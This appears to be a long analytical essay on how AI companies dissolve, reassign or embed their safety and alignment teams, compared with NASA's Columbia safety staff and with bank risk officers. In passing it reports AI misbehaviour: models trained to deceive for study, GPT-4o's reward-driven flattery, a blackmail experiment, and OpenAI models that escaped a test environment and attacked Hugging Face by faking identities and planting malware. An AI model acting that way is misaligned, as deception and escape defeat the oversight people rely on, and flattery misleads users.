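- Model organisms of misalignment are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the problem and test remedies. There was one paper. A company might fear alarming headlines, new regulation, or a lawsuit in which its own research proved that it had known about a danger.
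- Multi-agent safety is about accidents and collusion between AI systems. There were no papers in the sample, although DeepMind had done related work that the search missed. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
- Safety by design means replacing today's methods with ones that are safer from the start, for example by proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain limits. There were two papers. The research could take many years and might produce less capable systems.

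Anthropic has since done a good deal of work on model organisms. AuditBench is a large collection of them, and the company has also used them to test its own audits. Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might continue this work despite the general incentives, because its researchers pioneered the field.

Those incentives have also changed. A company that has to defend its audits in a risk report needs to show that they work, and it can do so by testing them on a model with a known hidden fault. The blackmail experiment showed that a frightening result can bring a company attention without obvious commercial harm. Compliance and publicity take researchers' time in other ways, but they have made this type of alignment research easier to justify.

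The other two gaps have had less help of this kind. Companies now run AI agents in large teams, so they have a reason to make their own agents cooperate, but much less reason to study what happens when those agents interact with a competitor's. The main early support for safety by design came from outside the companies, from a British government agency that committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees.

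Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies fund, since firms have good reasons to keep some work secret. Delaney and colleagues also left the values of staff and executives out of their analysis. That may explain why their account fits interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, less well. Interpretability has indirect commercial benefits and a weak effect on customers, yet it was the second-largest category. It had 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic. Incentives seem to influence what companies research but not fully determine it.

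### OpenAI's model behaviour team

In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped how its models talk to people, into the larger post-training group. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the work should be closer to the development of the main models. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left the team to start another project at the company.

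Part of the team's job was to reduce flattery, which annoys customers and is dishonest. Training can easily make it worse. That April, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, praise almost anything users wrote, and had withdrawn it within days. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The training method was much the same as before, but what counted as a good answer had shifted slightly toward what users enjoy.

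After the move, the team's work sounds a lot like product development. In its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* advertisement for the Personality and Model Behavior team, OpenAI lists the job under post-training and seeks someone "passionate about product-driven research". The team aims to create models that feel "uniquely tailored to each user", and the duties are researching personality and personalisation, building evaluations, and inventing new training methods. The duties don't mention flattery or deception. But OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement for a neighbouring team, Model Experience, covers ChatGPT's default character and lists trustworthiness among its goals.

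This is not a clear case of co-optation. The Model Behavior team was never purely a safety team, so personality research was within its mandate from the start, and one job advertisement is weak evidence of how a whole team spends its time. The move may even have helped, because a group that wants models to flatter less can achieve more by working with the people who set the training rewards than by sending them suggestions.

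The risk is that the team now answers to managers whose results depend on how much people like the product. Personalisation adds to this risk, because a model that learns what each user wants to hear has learned most of what it needs to flatter them. An outsider can't tell whether the safety part of the job survived without knowing whether the team can still insist on a change that makes users less happy. The GPT-4o episode doesn't show this, because users were already complaining and withdrawing the update was good for both honesty and business.

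### Should alignment researchers work on commercial models?

Some critics think the problem extends far beyond any one team. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls most technical alignment work "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers, governments and the press want well-behaved AI, so it would be well funded even if nobody feared a catastrophe. He argues that by making AI attractive to buy and easy to approve, alignment researchers speed up the arrival of systems powerful enough to help someone design a terrible weapon. Other people can then remove the safeguards or train a similar model without them. His main example is RLHF.

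Nielsen, a physicist and writer, says that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He would rather people strengthened institutions and defences outside the companies. He also warns researchers not to trust their own sense of what matters, because companies hire and keep people whose beliefs suit the market.

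Not all safety research at these companies makes models more capable. Teaching a model to forget how to make pathogens does not make it better at anything else, and restraining its pursuit of power could make it less useful as an agent. Nielsen argues more broadly that anything that makes a model safe enough to release also helps to sell it. In that sense nearly all successful safety work helps the company, just as good brakes help to sell cars. Whether this is a reason to stop the work depends on whether faster AI development does more harm than the work prevents. Nielsen offers an argument about that but no estimate.

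Researchers who work on commercial models reply that the work teaches them things they could not learn elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues argued in 2022 that alignment research had mostly been theory or small artificial problems, while training a model for real customers quickly showed what worked and what didn't. They said it also forced them to keep up with the technology, but acknowledged that it does not directly address the problems that would appear only in systems more capable than people.

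Anthropic's 2026 study of automated researchers describes a more ambitious version of the same plan, based on the expectation that AI agents will become superhuman at various intellectual tasks and that leading companies may let them take over alignment research. If that happens, the work will use those companies' models and computing power, and the people best placed to check it will be those who have done similar work by hand. The best method from the study's agents beat ideas from experienced human researchers, so this is no longer a distant prospect. But agents that are good at improving a safety score could presumably be just as good at improving any other score a company gives them.

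The disagreement is often about whether today's methods will still work on much more capable systems. In the discussion of *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a LessWrong post, one commenter objected that critics seem to disqualify anyone who works on a leading model, even people making commercial models more honest. Another replied that adjusting a model's instructions is worthwhile but has little to do with the "endgame". Another comment said that company employees probably know relevant things that outsiders don't, but also have more reason to fool themselves.

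Some commenters on *Product alignment is not superintelligence alignment* asked for evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models, while others asked for evidence that they would succeed. The second demand is more reasonable when a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. Anthropic's result on a model 4.5 times larger is a small piece of evidence that current methods would succeed, but people could still judge that model's behaviour, and the dispute is about models whose behaviour they can't judge.

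Production work is therefore easiest to defend as alignment research when it is designed to test whether its methods work beyond the current product. A team that trains a model to be honest on questions its users can check, and then tests it on questions they can't, learns something about future systems. If the team skips the test, it has still improved a product, and the company will probably praise it just as much, since customers will rarely notice the difference.

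Conflicts between safety and sales would also be informative. Suppose a team produces two versions of a model. Users prefer the first to the current model 60 percent of the time, but it hides its own mistakes in 4 percent of tests. They like the second no better than the current model, but it hides mistakes in only 1 percent. Releasing the first version once might be a reasonable compromise. If the company chooses the more popular version at every release for two years, its researchers will learn to stop building the more honest one, even though their published work will still be about honesty.

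## Teams dissolved and their members spread across the company

Companies sometimes close a safety team and send its members to other groups. This leaves more evidence than a gradual change in people's weekly work, because reporters cover it and the company usually has to explain it. But reporters often write about very different teams as if they did the same job. Of the four OpenAI teams whose closure or break-up has made news since 2024, only Superalignment existed mainly to do alignment research.

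### Superalignment and the 20 percent pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, which OpenAI admitted it did not know how to do. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

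Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. OpenAI described this as integrating the work more deeply with its research teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI started breaking up the team before its leaders announced they were leaving. Kahn doesn't say how many of the 25 continued with alignment research in their new groups.

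OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to count this. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the remaining 14 to 17 percent in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later tripled, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

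Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 amount. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If that is a share of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI broke its promise under the first two readings but not yet under the third. Under the third reading, however, the team would have received nearly all of its compute in the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team in the first.

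Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. That is more worrying for safety teams elsewhere, because it means the shortage didn't depend on a boardroom fight. In either case, a public promise was not enough to get the team its chips when executives wanted them for something else.

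OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and set out an approach that focused much more on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This changed the research agenda as well as how the teams were organised. A former Superalignment researcher could still be doing useful safety work under the new approach but no longer be working on the problem the team was created to solve.

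Superalignment is a better example of decoupling than of co-optation. For ten months, recruits and officials could credit OpenAI for its commitment of compute while executives repeatedly turned down the team's requests for it. The team's members still did the research they had joined to do until May 2024, though with too little compute, and afterwards OpenAI no longer claimed to have such a team. Some of the work moved to a competitor, Anthropic, which Leike joined, as did John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over alignment at OpenAI.

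### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, worked on policy for how the company and the rest of society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most work. When Brundage left in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish, the company distributed his staff among other teams. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, notes that Brundage did not say where anyone except the economists was going.

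OpenAI had been narrowing Brundage's job for some time. By Meyer's account, it once covered safety testing methods and research on current AI governance, but ended up covering only AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired senior policy staff with backgrounds in government and politics. One was Chris Lehane, who had done communications and policy work at Airbnb and became vice president of global affairs. Meyer suggests that some of Brundage's research on near-term policy went to these new hires. Fast-growing technology companies often give early employees' work to more senior hires, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered".

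A company can therefore take away much of a team's mandate without reassigning any of its members, by hiring someone more senior to do part of the job. This is hard to see from outside because each appointment looks like an expansion. Moving the work may also change it, since a department that lobbies is likely to produce different research on AI policy. Cunningham, who made the complaint about advocacy, worked in Brundage's former economics group.

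OpenAI offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent research. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was much less of a successor to Superalignment than its name suggests. Altman announced it in September 2024, on the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI closed the team and transferred its seven employees. The company called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", in a statement quoted by Data Phoenix, and said the members had moved to similar work in other roles.

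Mission Alignment didn't do alignment research, though The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it "Superalignment's successor" and Gizmodo guesses the same. Both names contain "alignment", and the teams existed only months apart. But according to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission. That is a form of oversight, and OpenAI may have lost something when it stopped. OpenAI had other people doing alignment research, and Gizmodo itself identifies Mia Glaese as the head of alignment in July 2026, five months after Mission Alignment closed.

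The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", assigned to study how the world will change in response to AI. It was unclear whether he would have any staff, and he left in July. His promotion closely resembles that of a safety lead who gains a title and loses a research group, except that Achiam had run a small team that explained the company to people.

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited WIRED's reporting that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. If those teams lost people or compute, that would matter much more for alignment research than the closure of Mission Alignment.

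### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could help cause a catastrophe and to design safeguards. Its leadership changed often. In July 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head, to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had once run Facebook's Responsible AI team, succeeded him. In April 2025 Quiñonero announced that he had become an intern on an OpenAI team working on healthcare, because he wanted to write code again after many years in management. A spokesperson said that several teams were already sharing the preparedness work. OpenAI advertised for a new head late that year, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

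In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW had repeated the report without asking the company first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

News reports agree that Scandinaro no longer heads the team and that senior researchers are responsible for separate subjects, including cybersecurity and biological risks. According to TNW, Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The reports disagree about whether those researchers and their colleagues still form a team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that Scandinaro's change of role was the only change, while the Financial Times reports that OpenAI has handed the team's responsibilities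 to others.

Whom the researchers report to matters more to them. TNW's original article said that senior people "inside the teams shipping the product" now made decisions about critical thresholds. OpenAI says the subject leads report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If so, they are still part of the safety organisation, and the main loss is a person below Jain whose whole job was to consider catastrophic risks together. If the leads take their orders from product managers, the change is much larger. Organisation charts from before and after July would probably show which account is right, but OpenAI has published neither.

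The timing attracted attention because OpenAI's models had recently escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. TNW notes that the company then slowed its next model in August, after the team most associated with such decisions had reportedly gone. Somebody still had the authority to slow it, which is some evidence against the gloomiest interpretation, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The earlier structure had also failed, since the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, and by every account the Preparedness team still existed then.

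The departures of OpenAI's safety leaders that summer are also weaker evidence of hostility to safety than they would be if other executives had stayed. The company lost its heads of safety and ethics and its chief futurist, but within about a month it also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's top deputy. One person described the departures to Axios as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders before the company went public.

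Whether Preparedness was co-opted depends on what its members did in the autumn of 2026, and the public evidence does not support a conclusion either way. If they were running the same tests for dangerous abilities with the same resources, OpenAI had only reorganised them. The team would meet all four conditions for co-optation if its members were spending most of their time making models better at biology and hacking while OpenAI kept citing its preparedness work.

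### Microsoft, Meta, Google and xAI

The fullest record of an executive breaking up a team comes from Microsoft, because Platformer obtained audio of the meeting. The Ethics and Society team had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. It helped product groups apply Microsoft's AI principles, which came from a separate Office of Responsible AI. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former employee said that people would read the principles and say they didn't know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and made rules where there were none.

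In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told them that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, given the harm the company had already done to society. "I don't think I will," Montgomery said, explaining that the pressures would stay the same. He denied that the team was going away and said it was "evolving" to put more of its energy into the product teams.

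The seven who stayed found it hard to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told them on a video call that it was eliminating the team, as part of 10,000 layoffs across the company.

Montgomery gave a commercial reason and an organisational one in the same meeting. Both could be sincere, and a designer who sits with the people building a product may well prevent more harm than one who visits them. But if the company moved people to ship faster, they would face the same pressure in their new jobs, with fewer colleagues to support them. Platformer did not follow the transferred employees, so its account doesn't show whether they were still working on ethics six months later.

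Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, which it kept. That could be true even though the company had closed the group that turned rules into designs. Employees said they had lost the link between rules and designs. The closure's effect on harm would depend on whether product teams had the time and skill to turn the rules into designs themselves.

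The team's influence had been limited even before the cuts. In 2022 it warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could produce near-copies of an artist's style when given the artist's name. It proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in several test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft says it changed the tool in response to the memo. The team based its case partly on the risk of bad publicity and damage to the brand, much as the ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues relied on legal risk.

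Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which dealt with elections, political misinformation and incitement, in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. Frances Haugen, a member of the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that this was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in safety. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, gave the same defence as Microsoft. He said Facebook had not disbanded the team but had integrated it into a larger central group so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation.

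The riot at the US Capitol came a few weeks after the reorganisation, and Haugen linked the two. Facebook's algorithms and rules would have been much the same with the old team in place, so the riot alone is not enough to judge how much the change mattered. Rosen's explanation is reasonable for a company whose election work had produced reusable tools, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks addressing political harm requires specialists who can't be reassigned between elections.

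In November 2023, Meta (formerly Facebook) split up its Responsible AI team, which had concentrated on bias under Quiñonero. The Information reported that most of its members were moving to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had left the team severely depleted and that it had little autonomy to begin with. This is one of the few cases in which the members' destinations are public. Meta did not publish their new duties, however, so the moves do not prove that they stopped working on safety.

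Google's best-known break-up of a safety team was that of Responsible Innovation, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles. WIRED reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the team after its leader left. Most of the staff moved to another safety function, trust and safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products. There they probably spent more time on immediate harms and less on whether Google should build something at all. The following month, Google DeepMind formed a new organisation for AI safety and alignment, which brought existing teams together and added one for AGI safety.

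The evidence from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly concerns individuals rather than teams. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) lists xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that lost senior employees in one week of February 2026. That month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a dead organisation at xAI. That would be neglect rather than diversion, because a company that never builds up a safety team has few researchers to redirect.

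News coverage makes team closures seem more common than they are, because reporters rarely write about teams that still exist. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI continued after the Ethics and Society team closed. Anthropic's alignment team recruited Leike and kept publishing, and OpenAI still had a head of alignment two years after it disbanded Superalignment.

### The case for embedding

Embedding means placing safety staff inside product or research teams instead of in their own team. Brockman has argued for closer integration since at least 2024, when he and Altman answered Leike's resignation by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In 2026 he said that OpenAI's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards, and that restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Calcalist's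 *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* presents this remark as a defence of breaking up the Preparedness team. OpenAI denies breaking it up, but the remark also works as a defence of the July reorganisation, which put the safety teams under Glaese.

The practical argument for integration is strong. A researcher who helps design a model's training can object to a bad reward before anyone uses it, while one who receives the finished model two weeks before launch can only list its faults and ask for patches. The reward that made GPT-4o flatter its users is the kind of choice an embedded researcher would see early. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, and that its members may know less about a model than the engineers who built it.

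Embedded staff also get engineers' attention more easily. A colleague who has spent months fixing the same code can explain a problem in terms the other engineers understand, and they are more likely to believe it is real. Outsiders who get involved only to object become known for objecting. Members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team seem to have known this, since they said they generally tried to support product development.

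David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He argued against learning mainly from feedback, writing that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Fast feedback works well for a chatbot that flatters people, because the company can withdraw it within days, but it works badly for a failure that nobody can reverse, which was the kind Superalignment existed to prevent.

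### The case for a separate team

A separate safety team can find it easier to object. Critics of OpenAI's July reorganisation argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product, The Next Web reports. An embedded researcher who wants to postpone a release has to persuade a manager whose own success depends on that release, and who may also write the researcher's performance review.

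The two arrangements are likely to catch different problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models have 100 serious flaws a year. Engineers could fix 80 of them without delaying a launch, but fixing any of the other 20 would cause a delay. Embedded staff notice 90 percent of each kind, or 72 of the first and 18 of the second. Their managers fix all 72 but accept a delay for only 6 of the 18, so the company fixes 78 flaws in total.

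A separate team sees less of the work and notices only 60 percent of the flaws, or 48 easy ones and 12 costly ones. But it has enough authority to win three-quarters of the arguments about delays, so the company fixes 57 flaws, including 9 costly ones. Embedding gets far more flaws fixed in total. If the costly flaws are the ones that could kill people, though, the separate team may be worth having even though it misses 40 percent of all flaws.

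A central team can also combine evidence from different fields. In the Hugging Face attack, models coordinated over several months, faked identities and planted malware. A hacking specialist would look at the malware, while alignment researchers would study the faked identities and the coordination to find out whether the models were hiding their actions from the people testing them. If each subject has a separate lead, someone above them has to combine their findings. Jain could do this at OpenAI, but she has many other duties.

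Dissolving a team can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and employees could point to a named team after a bad decision. When several people in different groups share responsibility for a risk, each can honestly say that someone else was covering the part that went wrong.

But a separate team does not make it safe to object, because an employer can dismiss safety staff in any part of the company. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", while they accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

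### NASA's safety staff

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a warning about safety staff who lack independence. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers worried about the damage and made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain any. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

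Much of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, was about NASA's organisation. Safety representatives had attended the important meetings during the flight, but the board described them as "present but passive" because they accepted the engineers' and managers' analysis without questioning it independently. They depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board thought that pressure over cost and schedule could easily influence their judgement, even if nobody intended it to.

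NASA had a headquarters safety office, which investigators of the Challenger disaster had recommended 17 years earlier. The office was independent on paper, but it lacked direct authority over the safety staff in the programmes, and the programmes still paid for much of the staff's work. The board recommended that headquarters take direct control of the shuttle's safety organisation and give it independent resources. It also recommended a new technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs, to decide on any exceptions to technical requirements.

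The people who recognised the danger were engineers working on the shuttle, so the case is not simply an argument for separate teams. A remote safety office might never have known about the foam. But the engineers lacked the power to get the images they wanted, and the safety representatives who attended the meetings had no means of testing what they heard. NASA needed people close to the work and an independent route for their objections.

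Superalignment had a similar weakness, even though it was a separate team with its own mandate and a famous leader. It relied on executives for compute from one quarter to the next. A safety researcher who thinks a model is deceptive needs compute to run experiments on it, just as the safety staff at NASA needed analysts. Without those experiments, the researcher has no evidence to set against the product team's results, even if they attend every launch meeting.

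The Columbia board studied a single accident with hindsight. It could not compare NASA with a similar agency whose safety staff had independent funding. NASA was also a government body under public scrutiny, and it knew the astronauts at risk by name. The report is good evidence of how dependence can silence safety staff, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much independence would have reduced the risk.

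### Risk officers in banks

Banks allow a comparison across many organisations. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published one in 2013, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied around 70 of the largest publicly listed American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, with data from 1995 to 2010. For each company and year they built an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. The index drew on facts such as:

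- whether the company had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive;
- whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- how much banking experience the directors on the board's risk committee had, and how often the committee met.

Pay is one measure of independence because it is a fair guide to whether other executives have to listen. A risk officer who earns a tenth as much as the head of trading will probably lose most arguments with that person.

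Ellul and Yerramilli then compared how the companies fared, mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). Companies with a higher score on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next, after allowing for differences such as size.

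Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Caution would then explain both the appointment and the lower losses, and a reckless bank would gain nothing by copying the organisation chart. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this problem by comparing the same company in different years, which controls for any caution that stays constant. It doesn't control for a change in attitude, as when a board becomes nervous, promotes its risk officer and sells its worst assets in the same year.

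In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks did better during the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. This too is a correlation, and it concerns shareholders' returns, which are only loosely related to harm to the public. But the study is more relevant to the argument about OpenAI than the previous one, because it deals with reporting lines, and OpenAI's safety teams report through the research organisation.

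Neither study measured whether risk staff sat with the traders or on a separate floor. Many banks have analysts who work beside the traders every day and a senior risk officer outside the traders' chain of command. So the bank evidence supports giving the head of safety high rank and access to the board, but it does not support keeping alignment researchers away from the people who train models.

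Banks also have decades of data on losses, and a risk officer can usually estimate what a bad position would cost. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a model that might deceive its testers. An AI company's head of safety would need research to support an objection, so authority without researchers would be much less useful there than in a bank.

A company could embed its safety researchers in model development while giving someone outside development control of their pay, promotion and budget. It could also let them take disagreements directly to the board. For alignment research, the budget is the hardest part to protect, because people with launch deadlines will want any compute the safety team isn't using. The nearest equivalent to funding from NASA headquarters would be a yearly compute allocation that the head of research cannot take back.

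## How common it is: interviews, staff counts and publication records

Individual cases show that AI companies sometimes move safety researchers to other work, but not how common this is. Ten diverted teams would be most of the industry's safety teams if there were twelve in total, but a small minority if there were two hundred.

### What a good measure would need

To measure displacement, researchers need to measure the same team's research time at least twice. Companies do not publish the ideal record, which would show each safety team's monthly hours on alignment research and the computing power it used, under definitions that stay the same when the company reorganises.

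The closest public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. A single week can't show a trend, and even a second figure could mislead. If safety had 12 percent a year earlier and total research compute has since grown fivefold, safety's share has halved but its compute has grown two and a half times. The figure also covers all safety work, so it might not change if the company moved chips from alignment experiments to classifier training.

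When Anthropic filed to sell shares, American securities rules required it to state how many people it employs, but not how many of them work on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing, including $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but none gives a figure for safety staff or safety compute. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that is right, even a published safety budget would need careful reading, because a company has reason to make the same budget look small to investors and large to officials.

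### Interviews with ethics staff

Researchers have learned most about daily work inside companies from interviews with people who work on "responsible AI", which covers fairness, accountability and related concerns. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Eleven volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

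Most interviewees described employers that acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press. Most also said that no available metric captured the effect of their work. Managers commonly judged them on revenue, and those in product teams often had to justify their work in terms of clicks or new users. Fast development cycles pushed people towards short-term goals that were easy to measure, much as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts.

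Rakova and colleagues also give a rare count of internal moves. Of the 15 people with official responsible AI roles, seven had transferred from other jobs in the same organisation, four of them from project management, two from research and one from the legal department. The study could hardly have found many moves out of responsible AI, because it recruited people whose current work included it and so excluded anyone whose employer had moved them entirely to product work.

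Ali and colleagues included former ethics staff, which partly solves that problem. They also interviewed four people who worked in machine learning but did not focus on ethics. One, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

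The ethics staff described launch deadlines, company metrics and constant reorganisation as their main obstacles. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch. An intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Staff had no formal authority, so they relied mostly on working relationships that took months to build, and each reorganisation broke these up.

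The response rate limits how well these interviews can measure frequency. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and completed 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. If, hypothetically, 15 of the 25 had lost most of their ethics work to other duties, the true share among 150 people could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the other 125 had, to 93 percent, if all of them had. People under strict agreements may have had the worst experiences, or they may simply work for companies with cautious lawyers.

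Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked what had persuaded companies to do more. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 and grouped the answers into six motives:

- publicity, public awareness and customer demand;
- regulation;
- the company's general situation, such as how it is funded;
- relevance to commercial success;
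- company culture and particular individuals;
- how easy the work is to carry out.

Participants most often named publicity and regulation as the strongest motives, and all of them mentioned the fear of bad press. One said the most effective argument was to point to other companies' failures. Another described an employer that worked on responsible AI but was afraid to say so in public, in case journalists found the effort inadequate. That company's announcements would therefore have led people to underestimate its work.

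Familiar topics also got more support than unfamiliar ones. A participant from a manufacturing company said that privacy reviews and bias tests got "lots of great traction", while accountability and effects on workers were "murkier". The arrival of generative AI made more people aware of the risks, but another participant said it "mostly pushed the innovation impulse". Both remarks fit the idea that companies can expand their safety work while narrowing it to the parts that outsiders recognise. But the interviewers set out to collect successes, so they would have heard less about work that companies dropped.

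| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | People at 19 organisations whose work directly affected AI products | People in research-only jobs |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current and former ethics staff at technology companies | Many people bound by non-disclosure agreements |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | AI ethics staff at eight technology companies | People in research-only jobs |
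| Wang and colleagues | 16 | People at 13 companies who knew how their employer set its priorities | Staff with no view of those decisions |

### From ethics staff to alignment researchers

None of these 93 interviews was aimed at alignment researchers, and two of the four studies left out people who only do research. Participants in the 2024 study came from industries including banking, entertainment and manufacturing, and four of them worked for companies with 100 or fewer employees.

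Ethics and alignment jobs differ in ways that affect displacement. An ethics specialist usually has to persuade a product team to change something, so a busy product manager can stop the work. An alignment researcher with enough compute can finish an experiment without a product manager's help. The researcher can also often find similar work at a competitor, as Leike did, which gives an employer some reason to keep the job interesting. The 11 volunteers in the 2019 interviews had no official time for responsible AI that their employers could take away, so their experience is evidence of neglect rather than displacement.

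One finding suggests that researchers can also be pushed away from product work. A participant told Rakova and colleagues that researchers might avoid product problems because these lacked research merit or because privacy rules would stop them from publishing the results. An alignment researcher who cares about publishing has the same reasons to resist product work.

The interviews apply best to safety staff whose jobs resemble the interviewees'. Evaluators who test a model shortly before its release also face launch deadlines, and safeguards staff also need product teams to accept changes. The finding about metrics probably applies more widely, since alignment research takes even longer than fairness work to produce a number that a manager can use. The interviews are weak evidence about researchers who study the internal workings of models and have no part in launches.

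### Staff counts

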